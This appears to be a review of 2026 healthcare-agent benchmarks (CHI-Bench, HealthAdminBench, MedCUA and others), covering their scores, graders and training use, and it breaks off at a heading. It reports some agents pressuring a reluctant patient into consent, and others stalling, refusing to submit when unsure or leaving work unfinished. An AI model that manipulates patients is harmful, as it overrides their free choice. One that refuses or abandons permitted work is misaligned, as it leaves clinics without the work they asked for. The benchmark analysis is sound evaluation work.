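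*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as patients' advocates. In one example, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker. The agent has to get the patient's permission to act, find out which plan pays, obtain a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. It can fail by not getting the walker or by getting it through an invalid route, for instance without permission. Some steps also can't be undone, such as releasing records to the wrong party, whereas a doctor can often cancel a drug order before the pharmacy fills it.

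CHI-Bench and FHIR-AgentEval test different parts of administrative work. CHI-Bench includes an insurer, a large rulebook and simulated people, but it doesn't have a FHIR server. FHIR-AgentEval does, and a program can score its tasks by rule. A later section covers HealthAdminBench, which tests similar paperwork through screens.

### Prior authorization for a cancer scan

American insurers pay for many scans, drugs and operations only if they have approved them in advance, a step called prior authorization. The clinic sends a request with supporting documents, and the insurer's nurses and doctors compare it with a written policy. They can approve it, deny it or ask for more information. The patient's doctor can contest a denial by speaking with one of the insurer's doctors in a "peer-to-peer" call or by filing an appeal. Doctors and their staff spend about 13 hours a week on prior authorization,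 according to a survey that *BABA-Bench* cites.

Language models write the letters for such requests fairly well. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found their clinical content strong and the administrative parts weak. The letters also differed by model in how well they reflected insurers' rules. Under "step therapy", an insurer pays for a drug only after the patient has tried cheaper ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always anticipated the grounds for a denial, while GPT-4o got full credit in only half of the 16 step-therapy cases. This gap would matter less if the model could look up the insurer's criteria, which CHI-Bench provides.

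Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) released *CHI-Bench* in May and revised it in October. In one of its tasks, a 67-year-old man who smoked heavily has just learned that he has lung cancer. His doctor wants a whole-body PET/CT scan to see how far it has spread, but the request is incomplete. The insurer's policy calls for four documents:

| Document | Where it is | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
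| Lung specialist's note | In the request | Nothing |
| Report of an earlier CT scan | In the request | Nothing |
| Pathology report | In the clinic's files | Attach it |
| Statement of how the scan would affect treatment | Nowhere | Ask the doctor to add it |

The agent then has to resubmit the request. A script checks that all four documents are there and that the request has moved forward. The task is to get the missing statement from the doctor, although most models could write a convincing one themselves.

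### A clinic, an insurer and patients who may refuse

CHI-Bench has 75 tasks, 25 for each of three jobs. In the first, the agent prepares authorization requests for a clinic. In the second, utilization management, it works for the insurer and decides on such requests. In the third, care management, it acts as a nurse who phones high-risk patients, asks for their consent to join a support programme, assesses them and writes a care plan. One task can involve several roles. For example, the agent may review a request as the insurer's nurse, pass it to the insurer's physician, and then act as that physician. It can't reopen the nurse's review after that.

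The agent has 87 tools across 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents (1,279 at launch, according to Press Advantage, 2026). The handbook covers insurers' medical policies, the procedures for each job, and instructions for the software. It includes anonymised policies from real institutions, but the patients are synthetic.

CHI-Bench's simulator keeps its records in a SQLite database and does not run on FHIR. Agents reach the records through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The paper mentions FHIR only to describe how the simulator links records to visits. A CHI-Bench score is therefore no evidence that an agent can search or write FHIR records.

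Claude Opus 4.7 plays all the simulated people, who know things that the agent must learn by talking to them. In one utilization management task, a doctor had requested a CT scan with a computer reconstruction of the upper gut instead of an ordinary endoscopy. During the call, the doctor conceded that nobody had tried an endoscopy under sedation and that the evidence for the new method included no randomised trials. The agent, running on Kimi K2.6, correctly upheld the denial.

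Patients have more elaborate scripts. One patient is a 76-year-old retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder who at first refuses to take part. She agrees only if the agent does five things, such as checking that she can talk in private and telling her that she doesn't have to recount her trauma. She won't agree during the call if the agent does any of seven other things, such as naming her diagnosis without permission or pressing her to involve her daughter. The agent can read her chart but can't see either list.

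### What a script can check and what needs a judge

A program first inspects the simulator's stored records and its log of events. It checks the final status of the case, the route it took, the required letters and forms, and whether the agent changed any other patient's records. The log matters because a correct final record doesn't show whether the agent followed a valid route. An LLM judge, again Claude Opus 4.7, then grades the reasoning in three separate votes. For the insurer's decisions, the agent must cite the right section of the policy by name. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both the program's checks and the judge's.

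The judge lowers the scores substantially. In 5,012 attempts scored by both the judge and the state-checking program, the two agreed 65.6% of the time, and the judge failed 90.3% of the attempts that the program failed. Since 864 attempts passed both, these figures imply that the program alone would have passed about 2,300. Scoring with the program alone would have been cheaper but would have more than doubled the success rate.

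A healthcare worker checked the judge's verdicts on nine attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with 66 of 69. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. When Chen, Metelski and colleagues replaced the judge with GLM-5.2 for three of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, which cut Claude's lead from 7 points to 1. This could mean that the Claude judge favours Claude's answers, or that GLM-5.2 is stricter about some kinds of answer. GLM-5.1 also lost 2.2 points, although the new judge is from the same series.

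### Thirty agents, 28% at best

Chen, Metelski and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and agent program, with three attempts at each task. These are seven of them:

| Agent program and model | One attempt (pass@1) | All three attempts (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Hermes, Kimi K2.6 | 15.6% | 6.7% |
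| DeepAgents, GLM-5.1 | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Hermes, Grok 4.3 | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepAgents, Kimi K2.6 | 3.1% | 0% |

The best agent completed 14 of the 75 tasks in all three attempts. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so today's would probably score higher. The program around the model also matters here. Kimi K2.6 scored five times as high in Hermes as in DeepAgents, where one malformed tool call can end the attempt.

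One healthcare worker who had not helped build the test completed 13 of 15 tasks. With so few tasks, that person's true success rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%, but even 62% is far above any agent's score.

The agents' results depended heavily on what the right outcome was. The published rates for the clinic's and insurer's tasks, pooled over all 30 agents, work out as follows:

| Working for | Right outcome | Tasks | Attempts passed |
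|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Submit a complete request | 8 | 38% |
| Clinic | Supply what an incomplete request lacks | 12 | 1.6% |
| Clinic | Get more evidence before submitting | 5 | 2.2% |
| Insurer | Approve | 9 | 31% |
| Insurer | Deny | 10 | 17% |
| Insurer | Hold the case and ask for more information | 5 | 3% |

(The remaining insurer task, where the case needed no coverage decision, defeated every agent.)

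Agents often finished a case when they had everything they needed, but they almost never did the right thing when something was missing. The PET scan task is in the second row, where about 17 of 1,080 attempts passed. Strict grading may be part of the reason, since all 90 attempts failed on each of nine clinic tasks. But the healthcare worker tried three clinic tasks in which something was missing and completed them all, so at least some of these tasks are feasible.

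Agents had less trouble talking to another professional. They passed about 55% of attempts at the four tasks that began at the peer-to-peer stage, and these tasks produced almost half of all successes on the insurer's side. These results contradict the paper's description of this stage as the hardest part of the insurer's work. The tasks were probably easier because they start near the end of the process, with most of the paperwork already done.

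In many failures, the agent left the work unfinished. In one attempt to get approval for shoulder surgery, Grok 4.3 gathered the evidence and assembled a request, which the software marked as not ready because 16 fields were empty. The agent had the information to fill them in, but it stopped and recommended the next steps instead.

Clinical reasoning is the largest reported category, with 35.4% of failures, but the label is rough. A program assigned many of the categories by searching for keywords in summaries that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, and "clinical reasoning" also includes failing to persuade a patient to enrol.

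### Does the handbook help?

On average, the agents opened only 29% of the policies that the answer key relies on. To see how much the handbook mattered, Chen, Metelski and colleagues removed parts of it and reran GPT-5.5. Without the procedures for each job, its score on the insurer's tasks fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the medical library barely changed its score on those tasks, so local conventions again mattered more than medical knowledge.

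For the clinic's tasks, though, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with neither part than with only one. With one part left, it kept checking the rules and refused to submit when it was unsure. With neither, it went ahead and submitted the request, and the grader accepted it. A hospital might prefer the more cautious behavior, because a wrong submission can be hard to take back, but the scoring favors submitting.

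### When "no" is the wrong answer

In 15 of the 25 care management tasks, the patient begins by refusing. Under the handbook's outreach protocol, a clear refusal is final once the nurse has briefly clarified the facts. The nurse should then close the case and leave the patient a way to come back. But the grader passes an agent only if the patient ends up enrolled, so an agent that follows the protocol and accepts the refusal fails.

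An agent that pushes too hard fails as well. GPT-5.4 phoned a man with kidney failure and diabetes, who told it he was doing fine with his routine. The agent kept changing its offer until he gave in, and the judge rejected his consent as illegitimate. This happened in 337 failed attempts. To pass, the agent has to be honest about the programme and get the patient's consent without pressure.

Claude Opus 4.6 managed this with a woman who had heart failure. It accepted that the decision was hers and promised not to contact her daughter. She enrolled, then told the agent that she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost. A nurse who hung up at the first refusal would not have learned that. But this patient's script sets conditions under which she will consent, while a real patient who says no may mean it. These 15 tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark, so an agent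 that always took the first clear refusal as final could score at most 80%.

In care management, agents passed only 11.5% of attempts with willing patients and 4.4% with refusing ones, so refusals don't explain all of the low scores.

### Twenty-five cases in one session

The tasks so far came one at a time. Chen, Metelski and colleagues also gave two agents all 25 tasks of one job in a single session, to be done in any order:

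| Job | GPT-5.5, one at a time | GPT-5.5, all 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, one at a time | Claude Opus 4.7, all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilization management | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | 1.3% | 0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

The average fell from 22.7% to 3.8%. The limit on how much text a model can take in at once does not seem to explain the drop. GPT-5.5 reached its limit in the prior authorization sessions and had to condense its history about five times in each. But Claude Opus 4.7, which can take in a million tokens and used at most about 70% of that on average, finished a similar number of cases.

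Judging by the logs, the more likely problem was poor organisation. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work in each and rarely went back to finish. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at the same time. Neither agent submitted any authorization requests, so the 8% on prior authorization presumably came from tasks that don't end in a submission. The agents also made only 10 to 20 tool calls per case, whereas a single task normally takes 60 to 80 steps, according to Press Advantage.

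This may be easy to fix. A hospital could have an ordinary program start a fresh session for each case, as the main test does. Claude Opus 5.5 divided up its work in a similar way in HealthAgentBench. The 3.8% is a good reason not to give an agent a whole day's queue in one session, but it is a poor estimate of how a sensibly designed system would perform.

In another experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent worked for the clinic and another for the insurer on the same 23 requests. A request counted as a success only if both agents did everything right. The clinic's agent alone had succeeded on 30.4% of these tasks, but together the two succeeded on none. Most cases stalled before the insurer's physician made a decision. Some of the drop is expected, because two agents that each succeed about 30% of the time would both succeed on only about two of the 23 requests. Still, five of the requests required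 a peer-to-peer call, and neither agent ever asked for one.

### FHIR-AgentEval: appointments and genetic tests

Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach in *FHIR-AgentEval*, which first appeared in February and then in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. Its 43 tasks involve managing appointments and genetic testing, and each runs on a resettable FHIR server. Each task has its own fixed checks for the agent's reply and the records on the server afterwards. PhysicianBench checks clinical orders in a similar way but uses an LLM judge for free text.

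Checking both the reply and the record is useful because either can be wrong alone. If a patient asks to move an appointment, an agent might tell them the correct new time without saving it, or save it but tell them the old time. A script can compare the reply with the record and will give the same result on every run.

Appointments suit this kind of test because their consequences are simple, and designers don't have to predict how a disease will respond. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, booking a slot makes it unavailable to later searches, and requesting a refill reduces the number left.

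Mokssit and colleagues compared five versions of an agent. Some could look up the FHIR specification, and some had a long-term memory built from earlier tasks, with or without access to the specification. Memory improved the success rate in all four experimental settings, mostly by preventing strategic mistakes such as choosing the wrong tool or confusing one type of resource with another. On unseen tasks, the best version with memory improved on the basic agent by 9.1%. There were only 43 tasks in all, so this is a gain of fewer than four tasks. Memory also helped Chen, Postelnik and colleagues' agent on MedAgentBench.

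### The labour of writing rules and roles

The written rules in FHIR-AgentEval are largely those of FHIR itself, which HL7 publishes free of charge. The designers mainly have to write the tasks and a check for each. That works as long as a script can check the task's outcome. It would not work for the call to the retired teacher, where the question is whether she consented freely.

CHI-Bench needed far more writing. Clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine helped develop the handbook. Claude Opus 4.7 then drafted 523 candidate tasks, with every expected action tied to a section of a policy or a nursing standard. Automatic checks reduced these to 172, which licensed clinicians reviewed and edited. The researchers then chose the final 75 to balance difficulty, diagnoses and outcomes.

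The project cost about $30,000, roughly half of it in model fees. Outside clinicians earned $55 an hour, so the other half could have paid for at most about 270 hours of their work, or 3.6 hours per finished task. The five authors who also reviewed tasks received no extra pay.

Other groups can rerun the test. Harbor, a platform for running agent tests, lists the 75 tasks and three of the long sessions, but all of them require the handbook. Users must request access to it, and its licence forbids sharing the documents. A hospital could substitute its own insurers' policies, but it would have to rewrite every answer key that cites a section of the old ones.

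## Working through the screen: HealthAdminBench, MedCUA and SimEHR

In CHI-Bench and FHIR-AgentEval, an agent reaches the records by calling tools. Clinic staff instead open the chart in one window and the insurer's website in another, read a scanned letter, and retype codes from one system into the other. A computer-use agent works in much the same way. It gets a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then gets another screenshot. Since spring 2026, several groups have tested such agents on imitations of medical software and on open-source programs.

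### Which interface is realistic?

*SimEHR* is the project page for a simulated record system from HealthRex, the Stanford group that also hosts PhysicianBench. HealthRex argues that an agent should work on screen, in the same software and the same way as a person, because developers improve whatever a benchmark measures. A test that supplies data through a programming interface doesn't measure whether an agent can find the right tab, read a scanned report, notice a result that nobody flagged, or sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft.

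Some of HealthRex's criticism is unfair to the FHIR tests. Its objection that other tests give the model information "already gathered and cleanly formatted" applies to exam questions, but agents in FHIR-AgentBench failed half of the questions largely because they had to gather the information themselves. An agent in PhysicianBench that mentions a referral in its note but never orders it has made much the same mistake as a doctor who forgets to sign. Scanned reports are a better example of what these tests miss, since the FHIR tests described so far contain only text and coded data.

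Software doesn't have to work like a person. If a hospital connects its agent to a FHIR server, a test on a FHIR server is the realistic one, even if it looks little like a doctor's work. A single request to a data interface can also replace a long series of clicks, and it still works after the vendor moves a button.

A hospital's software might not let outside programs write to the record, because certification doesn't require it. Insurers' websites and fax systems are a separate problem. *HealthAdminBench* notes that much administrative work runs through old systems with no usable data interface, so a hospital might want an agent that reads the chart through FHIR and fills in the insurer's form on the screen. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 healthcare release supports both approaches, with computer-use agents for places where data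 interfaces are inadequate and more than 20 plugins, some from data-exchange companies such as Redox.

Running the same tasks with and without the screen is the best way to measure how much the screen hurts an agent's performance. *MedUIGym* allows this comparison with 15,739 tasks from 17 sources. Its agents can work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, or send database or FHIR requests to the same records. Common errors on the screen include selecting the wrong record or control. Using FHIR requests removes the risk of clicking the wrong row, but an agent can still enter the wrong patient ID.

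### Four websites and 1,698 subtasks

Researchers from Stanford and the company Kinetic Systems released *HealthAdminBench* in April 2026, after watching administrative staff work for more than 100 hours. It consists of four simulated websites: an EHR that resembles Epic's, two insurer portals modelled on those of Anthem and Availity, and a fax system. The patients are synthetic. Of the 135 tasks, 60 involve prior authorization, 60 involve denied insurance claims, and 15 involve orders for medical equipment such as walkers.

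In one of the harder authorization tasks, the agent has to request approval through an insurer's portal. It collects details such as diagnosis codes from the EHR, fills in and submits the portal's form, and records the authorization in the EHR. In some of the equipment tasks, the agent should stop because a required document is missing or invalid.

The designers divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks. Scripts check 1,177 of them against the stored state of the websites. GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text such as the reasons for an appeal. An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask. Two specialists in hospital billing reviewed 40 of the tasks, and most of their corrections concerned local conventions, such as which denials go to which department.

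### Most of the steps, a minority of the tasks

The two headline results of *HealthAdminBench* come from different agents. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's computer-use software, had the highest subtask success rate, 82.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's, completed the most whole tasks, 49 of 135 (36.3%). The published rates for each type of task imply that GPT-5.4 completed 36 (26.7%).

The success rate is much lower for whole tasks than for subtasks, mostly because a task has 12.6 subtasks on average and all of them must pass. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 82.8% chance of passing each one, it would complete only about 9% of tasks (0.828^12.6). It completed three times as many because its failures were clustered in some tasks, leaving others with none. If the same failures had been concentrated in tasks where it failed every subtask, it would have completed about 83%. In practice, it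 missed two or three subtasks in a typical failed task.

Clustering also explains how Claude Opus 4.6 could complete the most tasks, 13 more than GPT-5.4, even though its subtask score can't have been higher than GPT-5.4's. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

The kinds of subtask matter as well. The last column shows Claude Opus 4.6 in the simpler program that the researchers wrote for all the models:

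| Subtask | Number | GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's software | Claude Opus 4.6, researchers' program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 419 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 88.5% |
| Writing notes | 515 | 84.4% | 74.3% | 43.0% |
| Filling in forms | 292 | 84.9% | 88.9% | 23.4% |
| Final action, such as submitting | 200 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 40.5% |
| Moving documents between systems | 149 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 49.3% |
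| Clinical reasoning | 123 | 77.0% | 61.3% | 32.0% |

A quarter of the subtasks involve finding information, and even the weakest agent passed 83% of those. These subtasks raise the subtask score but rarely decide whether a task succeeds. Final actions often decide it, since nearly every task has at least one and the two leading agents failed about a third of these actions.

Which score is more useful to a hospital depends on whether staff check the agent's work. An insurer can reject a request because one document is missing, so an agent that works alone needs a high score on whole tasks. If staff check every request before it goes out, an agent that makes two or three mistakes might still save time, as long as the mistakes are easy to find.

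The judge adds some uncertainty to both figures. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 60 subtasks. Each task has about four judged subtasks, so the judge's errors could compound as in PhysicianBench and, at worst, fail a perfect agent on nearly a quarter of the tasks. The judge might also favour its own model's writing. GPT-5.4's clearest leads over Claude Opus 4.6 are in notes and clinical reasoning, where judging free text probably matters most. The comparison with human reviewers can't rule out favouritism, because all 60 subtasks came from Claude Opus 4.6. But any favouritism can't have been very strong, because GPT-5.4 scored lowest of all the agents in both categories when it ran in the researchers' program.

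### The same model in a different program

With the researchers' program, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 15% of tasks instead of 36%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6% instead of 27%. A MedAgentBench score also depends heavily on the program around the model, but with screens the program has more to get right. It has to keep a useful history of screenshots, turn the model's words into clicks and handle files.

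The researchers read through runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it avoided downloading and uploading files, forgot details it had not saved in its scratch space, and rarely went back to the EHR when a portal required something unexpected. In the table, the same model passed 92% of the document subtasks in Anthropic's software, which suggests that the trouble with files came mainly from the researchers' program. That program has separate upload and download commands for agents that work from a list of page elements, but none for agents that work from screenshots.

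Instead of a screenshot, the agent can receive a list that names each button and field on the page, so it can choose "submit" without working out where it is. Agents generally completed more tasks this way, especially when the prompt also explained how the portals work. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from operating the screen rather than from insurance or medicine. The main results use screenshots because real portals seldom provide such clean, stable labels.

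Training on the same websites also helped. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, on recorded runs of 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 14, compared with 6 before training and 9 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only 35 test tasks, its lead over Claude is weak evidence that it is better at this kind of work.

The simulated websites are also easier for an agent to use than real ones. They never log the agent out or require a code from a phone or proof that the user is human, and their layouts never change.

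### MedCUA: imitation screens and real programs

HealthAdminBench covers paperwork, while *MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the screens that doctors and nurses use. The benchmark, from Microsoft Research Asia and Fudan University, appeared in June and has 216 tasks in 18 settings, such as emergency triage, intensive care and endoscopy. Agents see only screenshots and have 30 actions per task.

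Commercial hospital software is proprietary, so the designers rebuilt 15 of the settings as web pages from product manuals and descriptions of clinical work. The other three run real open-source programs. One runs OpenEMR, a full record system, and two run OHIF, a medical image viewer.

Each task has two versions of the instruction, with the same screen and scoring. The intent version gives the clinical aim, such as recording a triage assessment, as a senior clinician might put it. The step version lists the fields to fill in and the buttons to press. An agent that fails the intent version but passes the step version probably didn't know the procedure, while one that fails both probably couldn't carry it out.

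Providing the procedure made little difference to the strongest models. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks with the intent version and 56.5% with the steps, a gain of ten tasks out of 216. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 3.3 points. These models failed mostly at operating the software rather than at working out the steps. Some weaker models did worse with the steps, perhaps because they had more text to follow while looking for the right button. The best open-source model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fell from 18.5% to 13.9%.

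In PhysicianBench, by contrast, reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints. The two results are compatible because the tasks and interfaces differ. Recording a triage assessment takes much less reasoning than planning treatment for adrenal insufficiency, and an agent with ready-made FHIR tools doesn't have to navigate menus.

### Two successes in OpenEMR

Counting both versions of each instruction, every model made 432 attempts:

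| Model | All (432) | Rebuilt screens (360) | OpenEMR (24) | Image viewer (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 54.7% | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 8.3% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 49.2% | 8.3% | 35.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.2% | 14.7% | 4.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 37.5% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores on OpenEMR to nested menus, pop-up windows, strict checks on what the agent enters, and dense forms with small buttons. They treat the scores on the rebuilt screens as an upper bound for real commercial software. But the 8.3% that three models scored on OpenEMR is 2 successes in 24 attempts, and these models may each have solved one easy task in both versions. A true success rate of 25% would be compatible with that result. The OpenEMR scores are good evidence that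 it is harder for agents than the imitations, but they give little indication of how much harder.

Some of the lowest scores may have a technical cause. Qwen3.5-27B completed none of the tasks on the rebuilt screens, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 53. Yu and colleagues infer that the older model is better at finding things on a screen, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro is poor at it. Yet both low-scoring models could fill in medical forms from screenshots in HealthAdminBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 88% of the form-filling subtasks and Qwen 3.5 passed 45%. One possible explanation is that some models, including Gemini, usually give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels. If the program didn't convert these positions, many clicks would land in the wrong place.

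### Were thirty actions enough?

Most failures were timeouts. GPT-5.4 ran out of actions in 43.3% of its attempts, which accounts for nearly all of its failures. Yu and colleagues argue that raising the 30-action limit wouldn't have helped much, because 99% of successful attempts took fewer than 30 actions and half took seven or fewer. This argument is partly circular, since no attempt could go past 30. Better evidence comes from the logs, where only a quarter of the actions in a typical timed-out attempt were distinct, which suggests that the agent kept clicking the same wrong place.

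But that figure pools all the models, and most of the failures came from weak ones. The closed models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude, most often failed because the agent kept trying new things until it reached its limit. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with more time.

The one person who tried the test completed 20 of 24 attempts (83.3%) and needed more than 30 actions in a quarter of them. This success rate is well above GPT-5.4's 54.2%, though the person faced only medium and hard tasks from six settings and was not limited to 30 actions.

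### When finishing the task scores zero

An agent can reach the end of a form and still do harm. At the end of each attempt, a script compares the screen, the agent's final message and a hidden log of web requests with the expected values. The log shows what the agent's clicks actually sent to the system. The script looks for five kinds of safety violation:

| Safety dimension | Example |
|---|---|
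| Patient identity | Completing a form for the wrong patient |
| Data accuracy | Entering an implausible vital sign |
| Information fidelity | Reporting a finding that the image doesn't show |
| Record integrity | Creating a duplicate record |
| Workflow safety | Dispensing a drug before a required second signature |

A critical violation, which could directly harm a patient, has a weight of 1. A major one has a weight of 0.3 and a minor one 0.05. If s is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and V is the set of violations, then the score is:

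r = s − Σ w(v), summed over all v in V and limited to the range from −1 to 1

A completed task scores 0.7 with one major violation, 0 with one critical violation (the same as doing nothing), and −0.3 with one of each. A critical violation also ends the attempt immediately, so an agent that commits one before finishing the task scores −1.

These penalties are a clear improvement on a plain pass mark, but an agent can still make a dangerous error and have a high average score. An agent that completes 99 tasks safely and gives the hundredth patient someone else's drug averages 0.99, so the number of critical violations is worth checking separately. The published averages don't quite fit the formula. GPT-5.4 had no recorded violations and completed 54.2% of its attempts, but its average score was 0.563, so the program probably gives some credit for partial progress.

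In 9,936 attempts by 23 agents, the script found no critical violations, 53 major ones and 15 minor ones. Yu and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety, because most agents got stuck before they reached a screen where they could do harm. Their warning is sensible but perhaps slightly too strong for the best models, since the six closed models finished about 870 attempts and had only five violations, all minor. But those were the easiest attempts for the models, and stronger agents will reach the dangerous screens more often.

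### SimEHR: closer to what hospitals buy

HealthRex objects that the imitation screens used so far cover only what their tasks need, and that the open-source record systems, though some practices use them, differ a good deal from the commercial systems in most hospitals. SimEHR, a preview from autumn 2026, is a web application that copies the layout and behaviour of commercial record software. Practising physicians helped refine it over several rounds. It has screens for reviewing the chart, reading results, placing orders, writing notes and answering patients' messages.

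SimEHR is open source and runs on a researcher's own computer, so patient data needn't leave the hospital. A hospital can load its own charts as plain text files and change the screens to match its own. The preview comes with sample data, a demonstration task and two recorded agent sessions, one by Claude Opus 5.5. The recordings show that an agent can operate the software, but not how often it would succeed.

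HealthRex plans PhysicianBench-UI, a set of long, physician-written tasks in SimEHR. If it keeps the charts and tasks of the original PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues ran through FHIR, researchers could run one model on the same consultations with both interfaces and attribute most of the difference in results to the screen. They would need to give the agent enough time, since an action limit like MedCUA's would penalise the slower interface.

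SimEHR imitates a real product, and physicians who find it familiar can't tell from that whether agents will behave the same way in both. Checking this directly would mean running an agent in each, which requires a vendor's cooperation. *Screen2Bench* (2026) tries to work around the lack of access by building tests from recordings of people using the software. It argues that ready-made environments, including HealthAdminBench and MedCUA, can't cover the variety of patients, procedures and screen layouts across hospitals. Recordings could capture more of this variety, but each one shows only the screens that the person opened. If an agent takes another route, someone has to guess what the missing screens look like.

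### OpenAI's results of November 2026

The models tested in HealthAdminBench and MedCUA date from spring 2026 or earlier. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) presented new results on performance, safety and cost. OpenAI tested its own models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, at their highest reasoning effort. The evaluations covered physician-designed tasks from a doctor's EHR inbox and standardised administrative workflows.

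In one inbox task that Pennic describes, the agent reads a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafts a message to the caregiver about ibuprofen doses and cast care. It also writes a separate chart note. It leaves the message unsent and the note unsigned until a clinician approves them.

Reviewers rated GPT-6 Astra's work 99% clinically safe across 325 tasks. Physicians rated the work very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments, about two per task. If the 99% is a share of tasks, two to four of the 325 were unsafe. At that rate, a clinic that gave the agent 100 messages a day would get about one unsafe draft daily, which its doctors would have to catch.

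These figures are much higher than the earlier ones, but they measure something else:

| Date | Test | Agent | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | HealthAdminBench | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's software | Every subtask passed | 36.3% |
| June 2026 | MedCUA | GPT-5.4 | Task completed with no violation | 54.2% |
| June 2026 | MedCUA, OpenEMR only | GPT-5.4 and two Claude models | Task completed with no violation | 8.3% |
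| November 2026 | OpenAI's inbox tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Rated clinically safe | 99% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's inbox tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Rated very or extremely helpful | 93% |

A physician can find a draft very helpful even if it has an omission that would fail a subtask in HealthAdminBench. An agent that only prepares drafts can also earn a good safety rating more easily. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues recommended using agents this way for medication orders, so OpenAI's inbox task may be closer to sensible practice than a test in which the agent submits everything itself. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it announced the results together with the product.

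Computer use has improved outside medicine too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer work, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75. That may be acceptable for an authorization request running in the background, but it is too slow for a doctor with a patient in the room.

CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience are already applying OpenAI's agents to work such as referrals and prior authorizations, according to *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026). The spring scores probably understate what these agents can do, since the models are newer and HealthAdminBench showed how much a developer's own software can add. It is harder to say by how much, because a physician's rating of a draft can't be converted into a completion rate.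 HealthAdminBench's websites and scoring code are public, so an outside group could run GPT-6 Astra on the same 135 tasks. Running it on OpenEMR would be just as useful, ideally with many more than 12 tasks and more than 30 actions for each.

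## Training agents on FHIR servers

The HealthAdminBench researchers trained a model to imitate recordings of successful work. In reinforcement learning, a model instead makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to repeat what it did in the successful ones. A test environment already has the records, tools, tasks and grader that this requires. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes how researchers are turning existing benchmarks into training environments, and argues that the supply of rich, interactive environments now limits agents more than model size does.

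### How a grade becomes a lesson

Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on FHIR-AgentBench with a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question eight times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. Attempt i earns a reward r_i of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

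A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely, but limits how far one update can go. Everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so even a sensible search becomes less likely if the final answer was wrong. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from.

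With eight questions per step and 3,000 steps, a training run comes to about 192,000 attempts.

### Speed against realism

At that scale, small delays add up. The 90-second server restart that MedAgentBench would have needed before each attempt would take 200 days in total if the attempts ran one after another. Running 64 servers at once would cut this to about three days, but would mean paying for 64 servers. A doctor who spent one minute grading each attempt would need 3,200 hours. Environments are therefore better suited to training if they reset instantly, run in many parallel copies and grade automatically.

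The easiest way to make resets fast is to give up some realism. FHIR-AgentBench leaves out orders, and MedAgentBench discards them. But an environment can keep orders and still be fast enough. *MedUIGym* confines each order or note to the attempt that created it and leaves the underlying records unchanged, so many agents can work on the same patients at the same time.

Long tasks are harder to speed up. Knorr and colleagues limited the model to six turns and 12,000 tokens per attempt, while a PhysicianBench consultation takes 27 tool calls on average. If the only reward comes at the end, the model probably also needs more attempts to learn from a task that long. Simulating people adds more computation, since every reply requires another call to a language model.

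### From 20% to 77% on FHIR-AgentBench

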